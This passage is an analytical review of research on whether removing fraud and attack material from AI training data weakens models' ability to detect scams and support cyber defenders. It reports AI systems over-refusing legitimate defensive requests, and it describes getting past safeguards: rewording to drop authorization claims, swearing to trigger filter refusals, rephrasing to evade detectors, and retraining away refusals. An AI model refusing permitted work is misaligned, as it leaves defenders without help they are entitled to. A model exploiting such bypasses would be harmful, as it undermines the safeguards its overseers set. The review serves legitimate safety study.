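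A broad sense of what phishing looks like is therefore more useful than a single rule, at least against an attacker who knows the rule. Litvak's results don't show whether that sense comes from text about crime or from familiarity with ordinary email.

A more careful prompt allowed the models to block a suspicious email even when the domains matched. It helped most of them but led several to block far too many emails. Litvak then retested three models on ten emails that had fooled all of them under this prompt, and they let through nine, nine and seven. GPT-4o-mini described one attacker's domain as "established", although it had no way to check. Litvak concludes that the models lacked facts that no prompt wording could supply, such as the age of a domain.

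Outside sources often lack those facts too. In *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million*, Lu, Butler and colleagues (2026) extracted 31,288 links from scam text messages and looked them up on VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of more than 70 antivirus programs. VirusTotal had never analyzed 22,344 of the links, and no program had ever flagged 64% of the rest.

### Detection rates from 2024 to 2026

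An influential early study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 363 phishing emails, most of them written by language models, and 18 legitimate ones. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok-3 in December 2025, including on translated emails. The most recent test, *JEV vs. LLMs* (November 2026), compares a system called Jev with three language models, among them Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. Jev did best on every measure. Lu and colleagues tested text messages instead of emails.

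| Test | Harmful / harmless items | System | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 | 363 / 18 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.3% | 0% |
| Hasan and colleagues, December 2025, in English | 9 / 170 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 88.9% | 2.4% |
| Hasan and colleagues, December 2025, in English | 9 / 170 | GPT-4o | 88.9% | 10.0% |
| Litvak, March 2026 | 1,000 / 1,000 | GPT-5.2, average of six general prompts | 94.7% | 51.7% |
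| Litvak, March 2026 | 1,000 / 1,000 | GPT-5.2, best prompt | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| Lu and colleagues, May 2026 | 175,430 / over 230,000 | Llama 3.3 | 93.1% | 0.5% |
| *JEV vs. LLMs*, November 2026 | About half phishing | Jev | 98.0% | About 38% |

The last false positive rate was calculated from Jev's accuracy (79.7%), precision (71.4%) and recall, which are consistent only if about 49% of the emails were phishing. A detector with 71% precision can still flag many harmless emails.

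All the systems in the table caught most of the harmful messages, and they differed far more in their false alarm rates. Some of the best figures rest on very little evidence. With only 18 legitimate emails in the test, a system that wrongly flags as many as 15% of such emails could have raised no false alarms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had also written 101 of the phishing emails it was tested on. Its recall was 81% on the conventional phishing emails, which it had not written.

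The wording of the prompt can affect detection more than the choice of model. GPT-4o-mini missed fewer than 1% of the phishing emails when one of Litvak's general prompts stressed security, and 97% when another stressed efficiency. The model's weights, and so its knowledge, were the same in both cases. Heiding and colleagues similarly found that models detected more phishing when asked whether an email was suspicious than when asked about its purpose.

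Something similar may be true of people. Litvak cites a controlled study of 12,511 employees in which neither lectures nor interactive training significantly reduced how often they clicked on phishing links. This result is a reason to doubt that learning the signs of fraud is enough, although the National Crime Agency calls such knowledge the best protection.

Results also varied by language. Hasan and colleagues translated their English emails into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi. Claude Sonnet 4 then caught all nine phishing emails, but its false positive rate rose from 2.4% to 30.6% in Bangla, 24.7% in Hindi and 17.1% in Chinese. GPT-4o's rate rose less, from 10.0% to between 12.9% and 14.1%. Claude's training data may have included too little everyday business email in these languages for it to recognize normal messages, which would fit the role of ordinary text in the signals table. But the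 machine translations may also have made genuine emails sound strange.

### From a test set to an inbox

Phishing is much rarer in most inboxes than in these tests, which changes what the error rates mean. If π is the share of messages that are phishing, R the recall and F the false positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Suppose a company receives 10,000 messages, 100 of them phishing, and uses a detector with the rates that Hasan and colleagues measured for Claude Sonnet 4 in English. It catches about 89 phishing messages and flags 238 harmless ones (2.4% of 9,900). Its precision is 89 / 327, or about 27%, so nearly three out of four alarms are false. Claude Sonnet 4's precision was 67% in the original test, where 5% of the emails were phishing.

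Now suppose that removing crime knowledge lowers recall to 80% and leaves the false positive rate alone.

| Detector | Phishing caught | Phishing missed | Harmless messages flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 88.9%, false positive rate 2.4% | 89 | 11 | 238 | 27% |
| Recall 80%, false positive rate 2.4% | 80 | 20 | 238 | 25% |
| Recall 88.9%, false positive rate 10% | 89 | 11 | 990 | 8% |
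| Jev's rates in the November 2026 test | 98 | 2 | About 3,800 | 3% |

The fall in recall nearly doubles the number of phishing messages that reach employees, from 11 to 20, but precision barely changes, so a company that judged the detector by the share of its alarms that were genuine would hardly notice. It would notice a rise in false positives immediately, because staff would have to check hundreds more messages. Removing crime knowledge could cause either problem. The pruned version of Llama described earlier, for example, still caught every harmful request but raised many more false alarms.

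The available tests are also too small to detect a loss of this size. A model with 88.9% recall caught eight of nine phishing emails, which is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 57% to 98%. Researchers would need roughly 260 phishing emails for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 88.9% and 80% at the usual 5% significance level, or fewer if they compared the models' answers email by email.

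### Scams that begin as a conversation

Many scams contain no link or payment request at first. In a wrong-number scam, the scammer sends a friendly message that seems meant for someone else, then gradually builds trust with whoever replies. Lu and colleagues collected 175,430 scam messages and conversations that users posted on Reddit between June 2020 and December 2025. Scams that try to start a conversation grew by about 100% a year, while those that ask the victim to click a link grew by 57%.

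The researchers simply asked four models whether each text looked like a scam. Llama 3.3 missed 6.9% of the scams, and OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 18.8%. All four had trouble with wrong-number and romance scams but did well on fake postal notices and road-toll demands, which follow fixed templates. *Scam Shield* (2025) found a similar pattern with a detector trained on scams. The detector caught more than 97% of loan, finance and pet scams but only 73% of romance scams.

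The opening of a wrong-number scam may show none of the five signals in the invoice email. Only someone who knows about the scheme has reason to be suspicious, so a model would have to learn about it from warnings, victims' accounts or examples. Filtering out that material might reduce a model's ability to detect these scams more than its ability to detect invoice fraud. But the model may have less ability to lose, because even unfiltered models do worst on these scams.

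Llama 3.3 had a very low false positive rate, but the harmless texts in the test were taken from conversations on everyday topics, which look quite different from a bank's security notice or a courier's delivery message. A model could do well on this test even if it recognized fraud and phishing only coarsely.

A model that detects scams well can still misidentify the type of scam. In *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026), two commercial models scored 0.97 and 0.87 at detecting scam scenarios, but both often confused particular types. The type matters because it determines whether the victim should call a bank, block a number or do something else. Google's Gemini also classified 351 harmless messages as scams.

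A safety filter can also prevent detection. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5 through a service that refused to evaluate 6,149 of the scam texts because of "inappropriate content" such as profanity. A scammer could exploit this by swearing in the first message.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment seems to have removed fraud or phishing text from a model's training data and then tested whether the model can still detect scams. Controlled removal experiments have covered other subjects, such as biology in EleutherAI's work. *Scam2Prompt* (2025) is closer in subject, since it examines how language models can include links to scam sites in answers to innocent requests. It proposes removing suspicious links from the training data or weakening the model's memory of them. Filtering out links would remove much less than filtering out fraud in general, although it could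 still delete security bulletins that list dangerous sites. The proposal doesn't include a test of scam detection.

A cheaper alternative would be to compare many existing models and check whether the better scam writers are also the better scam detectors. They probably are, but this wouldn't reveal what removal does. Suppose that G is a model's general ability, K is its crime knowledge, and its scores for production and recognition are

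P = aG + bK and R = cG + dK.

Removing crime knowledge lowers K and leaves G roughly unchanged, so the loss of recognition depends on d, the contribution of crime knowledge to detection. Across existing models, however, G and K tend to rise together, because larger models learn more about everything. P and R would therefore be strongly correlated even if d were zero.

The available results fit this picture of general improvement. Topcuoglu and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 labeled 50% of texts correctly at 8 billion parameters and 61% at 70 billion. *Scam2Prompt* found that more capable models in Google's Gemma 3 family were more likely to produce malicious output. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best detector that Heiding and colleagues tested, and it also wrote phishing emails that persuaded 54% of recipients to click, the same share as emails written by human experts. None of these studies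 changed a model's crime knowledge while holding its general ability constant.

Statistically adjusting for general ability wouldn't fully solve the problem, because models from different companies also differ in training data, post-training and how they respond to a given prompt. For example, in Litvak's results, the careful prompt that allowed models to override the link rule produced a false positive rate of 8% in GPT-4o-mini and 68% in Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5.

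A direct test could adapt EleutherAI's design. Researchers would train otherwise identical models on four datasets: the full data, the data without fraud manuals, the data without manuals or scam samples, and the data without manuals, samples, or warnings. They would test each model on hundreds of recent scams and genuine notices from the organizations that scammers imitate, using several prompts, including some that list the signs of a scam. Comparing the results would show which kind of text supports detection and whether a list of signs in the prompt could replace it. The models would have to be large enough that the one trained on the full data detects scams reasonably well.

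### A separate detector beside a filtered model

A developer could remove crime knowledge from the general model and train a separate detector on real attacks. The detector could be a model like BERT, a small language model Google released in 2018 that can classify text but isn't built to write it. The developer would then avoid using those attacks to train a model that could write new scams.

Samples of common phishing are plentiful. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Modern Phishing Email Content* (2026) reports collecting 3.8 million reported phishing emails, 2.9 million of them usable, in 13 months. It also notes that such emails often contain invisible text meant to evade detection, so a detector should read only what the recipient would see.

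Small detectors can do very well on material similar to their training data. Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, fine-tuned BERT on phishing and legitimate emails, and it classified 98.55% of the validation emails correctly. In a separate small test, two Llama models without this training caught eight and six of 20 phishing emails. But BERT's result may overstate how well it recognizes phishing. The legitimate emails came from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001, while the phishing emails dated from 2015 to 2024, so a detector could separate them partly by period and company without learning much about phishing.

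The main weakness of fine-tuned detectors is that they do worse on unfamiliar material. Topcuoglu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 1,200 texts, and it then labeled 59% of similar texts correctly. On nearly 60,000 texts from a security company, its score dropped to 39%. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, which had no such training, scored about 60% on both collections. The researchers see this as a sign that knowledge from pretraining helps detect unfamiliar scams. That seems plausible, but Llama is also more than 600 times larger than BERT, so its advantage could come from a better general understanding of language, which removing crime knowledge would leave in place.

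Phishing written by language models causes similar problems for detectors. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested ten dedicated detectors without retraining them, and nine did worse on machine-written phishing than on phishing written by people. The detector that did best on human-written phishing fell from 0.78 to 0.53, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The human-written and machine-written emails differed in more than authorship, so *SoK* also ran a test that kept the instructions the same and changed only the model writing the emails. In that test, the same detector caught 7.4% of the phishing written by the model DeepSeek, while another detector caught 87.8%.

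Some detectors seem to have learned the usual phrasing of an attack. For one commercial detector, urgent wording was 23 to 41 percentage points less common in the emails it missed than in those it caught, and requests to log in or submit information were also less common. A criminal could try to evade such a detector by asking a language model to phrase the attack differently.

This problem can affect large general models too, though perhaps less. When Hasan and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite 189 phishing emails in polished business language, Claude Sonnet 4 missed 24, GPT-4o missed eight and Grok-3 missed none.

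Fine-tuning a larger model doesn't guarantee a good detector either. Lu and colleagues tested a version of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model that its developer had fine-tuned on artificial fraud conversations. It flagged 60.2% of the harmless texts. In the inbox of 10,000 messages, that would mean almost 6,000 false alarms. A detector trained only on attacks can learn to flag almost anything, so its training data also needs many realistic harmless messages, especially ones that resemble scams.

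A filtered general model could still help such a detector with new scams. Chen, Wu and colleagues describe a system trained only on older phishing and harmless emails that used language models to identify persuasion and other social cues in each message. Those cues also helped it detect phishing it hadn't seen. A filtered model might still recognize many of them, because advertising and ordinary arguments often use persuasion too. It could also look up recent scam examples before judging a message, as the system in *LLM-Assisted Authentication and Fraud Detection* (2026) does.

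For high-volume phishing that follows known templates, a separate detector therefore looks like a good way to preserve recognition while filtering the general model. It works less well on new scams and needs frequent retraining. It also doesn't help the general model decide which requests to refuse. If a customer asks why the detector flagged a message, the filtered model has to explain another program's result, and it may invent a reason if it doesn't recognize the scam.

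## Helping defenders with malware, intrusions and vulnerabilities

A bank customer with a suspicious message mostly needs a verdict and some advice, but a security team that finds a suspicious program on its network needs a detailed analysis. Removing attack material could therefore hurt the security team more than the customer. Models can also fail defenders by refusing to answer questions they could answer.

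### What defensive work requires

Malware analysts work out a program's purpose by reading its code, or by running it on an isolated machine and recording which files it changes and which computers it contacts. They then write rules that help other machines detect it. Analysts have to read unfamiliar code and recognize tricks from earlier malware, but they don't have to invent new ones.

System hardening means closing off ways into a computer before intruders try them, for example by switching off unused services, restricting what each account may do and installing updates. Product manuals cover most of this. Knowing how intruders work mainly helps a defender decide what to fix first.

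Of these defensive tasks, finding vulnerabilities is the most similar to an attacker's work. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider make a system do something its owner didn't intend. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes this task for an agent, a model that uses software tools over many steps. The agent receives a whole software project with no hint about where the flaw is. It has to trace how data moves through the program, pick out likely weak points, and construct an input that reaches the flaw and triggers it. Defenders and attackers do the same work until they have that input, which a defender uses to prove that the flaw is real before writing a patch, and an attacker uses to begin a break-in.

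| Task | Mostly defensive knowledge | Knowledge shared with attackers | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System hardening | Settings, permissions, updates | Which weaknesses intruders try first | Small |
| Malware analysis | Isolating samples, writing detection rules | Reading program code, how malware hides | Large for reading, smaller for writing |
| Vulnerability finding | Writing and testing patches | Locating a flaw and proving it is real | Nearly complete until the patch |

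The last column is an estimate. If a model learned these skills mainly from text about attacks, a filter aimed at malware and exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) would most damage its ability to find vulnerabilities and least damage its ability to harden systems. But much of this work depends on general programming skill, which a developer would want to keep.

### Refusals at a student competition

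In the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, teams of students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 legitimate requests from this competition. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, all from 2024.

| Requests | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| To Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
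| To GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| To Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Hardening had the highest refusal rate, although it overlaps least with attack. If refusals depended on how an answer could be used, hardening would probably not have the highest rate.

The refusal rates are probably too high. Software counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, but a good analysis of malware might well contain some of them, such as "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". When three of the researchers read 200 responses, they labeled 35% as refusals, while the software labeled 50% as refusals. If the software overcounted by the same proportion everywhere, the overall rate would be about 8.5% instead of 12.2%. The rates for single tasks may also be based on few requests.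 Knowing only the type of task barely helped to predict a refusal (an AUC of 0.57), which suggests that most requests fell outside the categories with high rates.

Campbell and colleagues also searched the requests for 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell". The models refused 30.5% of the requests that contained one and 11.2% of the rest. Judging from these percentages, though, only about 120 requests contained such a word, and they account for roughly one refusal in eight. A classifier predicted refusals much better, with an AUC of 0.83, from each request's embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. They conclude that the models react to a general resemblance to harmful requests, which defenders can't avoid because they have to talk about attacks.

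Models refused students more often when they mentioned their authorization, for example by writing that they were on the defending team, than when they didn't (21.8% against 11.6%). After the researchers reworded such requests to leave the authorization out, the rate fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop might have occurred without rewording, because models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. Models refused 50% of requests that contained both an attack word and a claim of authorization, but that figure is based on only an estimated ten requests.

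Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of authorization marks a request as sensitive, and that models may have learned to treat such claims as suspect because jailbreaks often include false ones. Doing so is partly reasonable, since anyone can claim to be authorized and the model cannot check.

### What newer models do

*Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 150 questions from a public forum for security professionals. Three experts sorted the questions into harmless, ambiguous and high-risk groups of 50. The ambiguous group is the most relevant to defenders because it contains dual-use questions and questions where the user's authorization is unclear. The table shows how some of the models responded to those 50 questions with no earlier conversation.

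| Model | Full answer | Limited answer | Refusal | Blocked by the provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 21 | 0 | 4 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 33 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 48 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All eight models (400 responses) | 301 | 76 | 9 | 14 |

The models themselves refused only 2% of the ambiguous questions. More often they gave a limited answer that left out the practical details, which a refusal rate would not count. For GPT-5.6 Sol, every complete denial came from the provider's separate safety system. The eight models gave full answers to a sample of 25 harmless questions in 199 of 200 cases. They also fully answered 102 of 200 high-risk requests, so in this test they erred at least as much toward helping attackers as toward refusing defenders.

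These results can't show how much the models improved after 2024. Forum questions differ from requests that students make in the middle of an attack, and Yang and colleagues kept only questions that all three experts classified the same way. The team counted an answer as full if the model supplied what the user asked for, without checking whether the advice worked.

Defenders themselves report more trouble. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), many were getting high refusal rates from leading models in August. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) called the safeguards on its public models, including Claude Opus 5.5, conservative and said they "block most cyber work". Yang and colleagues tested the older Opus 4.6, and companies may have tightened their safeguards since then as models became better at hacking.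 Professional defenders probably also ask for riskier things than people on a forum do.

### Repairing a refusal and filling a gap

A model that refuses a request may still have the knowledge to answer it. One student asked Llama 3.3 for a tool that would try default passwords across the competition network, and the model refused. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the request to leave out the competition, the model answered in full, so the first refusal came from misjudging the request rather than from missing knowledge.

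Later training can change such judgments without teaching the model anything about security. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters whose compliance with harmless requests on sensitive subjects fell by 10.5% during one stage of safety training. Compliance rose by 9.9% in the next stage, which merged the model with a version trained for general ability. In an earlier comparison using the same training data and method, a 501-billion-parameter model refused about half as many harmless requests as one with 100 billion, but was slightly worse at refusing harmful ones.

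Rewording a request won't help a defender if the developer has removed the knowledge by filtering or by deleting reserved weights, as in Selective Gradient Masking. A model that doesn't know how a type of malware survives a restart has to learn it through further training or read about it in the prompt. A published bulletin could provide this information for well-known malware, but analysts also examine programs that nobody has written about.

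The two failures can look the same because a model may respond to an unfamiliar subject with a blind refusal. Testers could tell them apart by writing the first words of each answer for the model, as Orgad and colleagues did, and having security experts grade the rest. If the continuation is correct, the refusal was a misjudgment. If it is fluent but wrong, the model lacks knowledge that the developer needs to supply, and training it to refuse less would only produce more wrong answers.

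Judging which cybersecurity requests to refuse may require some of the knowledge that a filter removes. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers base refusals on the content of a request rather than the user's apparent intent. The framework scores how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much the answer would help defenders, how often legitimate users ask for such help, and how technically complex the task is. One of its examples is a request to scan a private codebase for common flaws, which could be routine testing or the first step of a break-in. A model that knows little about hacking can estimate how often programmers ask for such scans, but it can't easily estimate how much a scan would help an intruder. The biology results for Token Inoculation also suggest that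 this knowledge helps, because models that had kept more hazardous knowledge tended to be more selective in what they refused.

### An open-weight model and its missing attack material

Reflection AI released Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. The company says it curated the training data to exclude operational attack content, such as exploit collections, malware source code and "operational tradecraft", and also trained the model to refuse harmful cyber requests. Beam is one of the few large models whose developer reports leaving out such material.

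It isn't clear how thorough the exclusion was. Reflection AI's account of its pretraining filters covers duplicates, personal data and sexually explicit or similar content, but not malware. The company says it plans to use filters tailored to individual harms in future training. It may have excluded attack material only from later stages of training, or only when choosing specialized collections of code. In either case, the model could still have learned a lot about attacks from ordinary web pages.

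To measure what Beam could still do, Reflection AI used 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, a firm that tests AI systems for security risks. In each, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. Beam worked alone and could issue up to 1,000 commands per challenge. It solved nine of the 14 easy challenges, about half of the 21 medium ones, and a few of the 14 hard ones, but not the one expert challenge. The company calls this "competent but clearly bounded". Beam did better than every other Western open-weight model in the comparison, while the two best models overall solved 31 challenges.

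Beam kept considerable attack skill, whatever the company excluded from its training. The results don't show how much the exclusion achieved, because there was no otherwise identical model trained with the excluded material. Beam solved fewer of the easy challenges than most of the other models, which solved all or nearly all of them, but it solved the second-highest number of hard ones. If missing knowledge had been the main obstacle, it should have hurt at least as much on the hard challenges. Beam's refusal training might have interfered with some easy ones, though this is a guess. Reflection AI also ran the tests with general-purpose control software that it hadn't tuned for security work, and it expects better software to raise the scores.

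Reflection AI's assessment of cyber risk doesn't test whether Beam can explain malware, harden a server or find an intruder in a log. Its challenges test vulnerability finding, which defenders also need, but only as a step in a break-in. The company counts the benefit to defenders among its reasons for judging the release acceptable, and there may be such a benefit, but these results don't measure it.

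In its refusal tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests about cyberattacks. Across all 15 categories of harm, it answered 87.7% of clearly harmless requests but only 70.8% of those in a gray area that the company considers permissible. Many of a defender's questions would fall into that gray area. If cybersecurity is typical of the 15 categories, Beam would decline or sidestep more than a quarter of these gray-area questions. A security team could remove the refusals by training the model further, and a criminal could do so just as easily.

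Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) has a similar gap, because it compares a model with others only on hazardous knowledge and attack, though it notes that security skills can serve attackers or defenders. Before releasing the model, which has 32 billion parameters and open weights and is built for programming, Meta gave it a version of the WMDP-Cyber exam, on which it scored 63.6%, and three sets of hacking challenges. It solved ten of 40 challenges in one set and one of 12 in another, and it failed to take over any of ten practice machines. A developer could use such tests to check whether a filter made a model worse at producing attacks, but would learn almost nothing about whether the model could still recognize them.

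### Whether defense requires a model that can attack

The post *On excluding dangerous information from training* argues for leaving security knowledge out of general models. Its author, who has a background in cybersecurity, says that the subject is narrow and self-contained, that most users never need it, and that a small classifier could find the relevant text. Models learn slowly from examples, so even a filter that missed some documents would make them much worse at security tasks. People with a professional need could train specialized models. Criminals would have to do the same or retrain an open-weight model, and both take skill, money and time.

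The proposal would remove both manuals and warnings, so it avoids having to separate them, which is the hardest problem in filtering for fraud. It would exclude material on known vulnerabilities, exploitation techniques and hacking tools. It would also exclude material on antivirus methods, the protections that operating systems use against exploits, and fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs to expose its flaws. The author considers technical accounts of real incidents a more debatable case.

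A commenter objected that a model without security knowledge would write insecure code, and that hurried users would ignore any warning about it. The author replied that programmers need to know about common flaws and how to avoid them, and that developers should probably keep this information in the model. The author added that programmers don't need exploitation techniques, and that compilers and operating systems apply the protections automatically.

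This is a good answer for programmers but not for the other defenders. Someone hardening a server has to check that those protections are switched on, and a malware analyst has to recognize the techniques that get around them. The author accepts that professionals would need their own models. The proposal therefore divides knowledge between models, and it will work only if defenders get the specialized ones.

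Zhuo and colleagues reject filtering as a main line of defense. They argue that the danger comes mostly from general reasoning and programming ability, which allow a model to find a flaw in software that never appeared in its training data. An agent can also look up techniques while it works. And attackers can afford to fail often. If p is the chance that an attack succeeds, V the average gain from a success and c the cost of an attempt, then attacking pays whenever

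pV > c.

Suppose an attempt costs $1 and a success brings in $1,000. The attacker makes money as long as more than one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. A filter that cut the success rate from 2% to 1% wouldn't end such attacks, because they would remain profitable. It would still be useful, because it would halve the number of victims for a given number of attempts.

They conclude that defenders need agents that can attack, so that they can find out which flaws criminals are likely to exploit and fix those first. They propose three safeguards:

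- Developers would test each version of an attack agent and assign it to a release tier according to its skill.
- The agent would work only in cyber ranges, isolated copies of real systems, with limited tools and logs that reveal any tampering.
- Developers would turn its discoveries into patches and tests, and use them to train separate agents for detection, diagnosis and repair. Only these defensive agents would go on general release.

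Zhuo and colleagues dismiss access controls partly because restricted models can leak or be copied, but the attack agents in their own plan would be restricted models too. Isolation limits what an agent can do inside the range, but it doesn't help once someone has stolen the weights. Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that keeping such abilities in responsible hands remains a significant challenge.

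They also consider the objection that AI progress might stall before the danger becomes serious. That objection weakened in August 2026, when OpenAI, according to Axios, delayed a new model after it reached critical hacking abilities in safety tests. They also say that good attack data is scarce, because publishing real attacks is ethically awkward and experts take a long time to label malware. If so, a filter would remove the material that a developer would find hardest to replace.

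The two sides disagree mainly about where attack skill comes from. The post's author expects a model to need either strong research abilities or great inventiveness to make up for missing security knowledge, and hoped this would provide extra time. Zhuo and colleagues think agents can already compensate for much of that gap. Beam's results somewhat support this second view, but only if the company's exclusion was thorough. If general ability can replace attack text for an intruder, it should also replace some of it for an analyst. Filtering would then hinder defenders less, but it would also protect them less.

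The third safeguard also assumes that an agent can diagnose attacks well without being able to carry them out. Examples of flaws with their repairs might teach it enough, much as labeled scams can train a detector that can't write. But diagnosing a flaw requires explaining it, and an agent that can explain exactly how a flaw works has done a large part of the attacker's job. Zhuo and colleagues present no experiment that tests this assumption.

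### Fuller versions for vetted users

Rathi and Radford suggested giving the public a filtered model and trusted users an unfiltered one. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic set up programs that vary access by user, although the parts the companies describe rely more on safeguards and extra training than on removing knowledge.

In August 2026, OpenAI introduced two tiers of its Daybreak program in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adapted to defensive work such as malware analysis, incident response and code review. Daybreak Red offers models with special security training for vulnerability research and for testing whether exploits work. These models require separate approval, according to OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Red*. The first of them was GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI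 built by training GPT-5.6 Sol further. Jungco (2026) writes in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* that it is meant for advanced defensive work that general models often refuse.

The tiers are divided roughly by how much the defensive work overlaps with attack. Malware analysis is available in the tier with general models, while proving that a flaw is exploitable requires the more restricted tier. In November, OpenAI added a stronger model. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as able to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, reports that only a small number of approved customers could use it at first, because of concern that attackers could use it to greatly strengthen cyberattacks.

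Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers, which give security professionals advanced cyber capabilities and fewer blocks from the classifiers that screen cyber work. The program includes Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which are also publicly available, so vetted users get the same models with looser safeguards. It also covers the more restricted Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program*, an earlier version had a single level of access, and users need a paid plan or access through a business platform.

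These arrangements keep crime knowledge in the weights and control who can use it. They don't show whether either company also lowers the model's cyber skill during training. Unlike removal, access control lets a company loosen a safeguard for one customer without training another model, and tighten it again if the customer misuses it. It also addresses the problem that students met in the competition, because a company that has checked a customer's identity doesn't have to rely on the model to detect false claims of authorization.

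The weakness of this approach is that it depends entirely on the safeguards. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing*, which describes a program that gives selected organizations access to Mythos, that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else has safeguards robust enough for a general release of such a model. It calls making them both strong and precise "a major challenge". This is a reason to filter the public model as well, as Rathi and Radford suggest. A company can add security skill to a finished general model, as OpenAI did with its cyber models, though OpenAI doesn't describe the general model as filtered.

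Companies can also share a model's findings without sharing the model. In October 2026, Anthropic (2026) launched OSS Scanner, which scans open-source projects for flaws for free if they sign up. Maintainers learn about flaws in their own code without needing access to a model that could find flaws in other people's. The flaws still have to be fixed, however. Anthropic says that its Glasswing partners found many vulnerabilities, but that this has not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

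Vetted access isn't possible with an open-weight model, because the developer can't choose who downloads it. Releases of such models also limit how long this approach can work. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that defenders have a limited period in which to use advanced AI before strong attack abilities become widely available. Filtering open-weight models could lengthen that period if it works for cybersecurity, but Beam's results are not strong evidence that it does.

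Many people who need defensive help will never apply for vetted access. An office worker who receives a strange script by email, for example, will paste it into whatever public model is available. The help they get will depend on whether that model can identify what the script does and will explain it.
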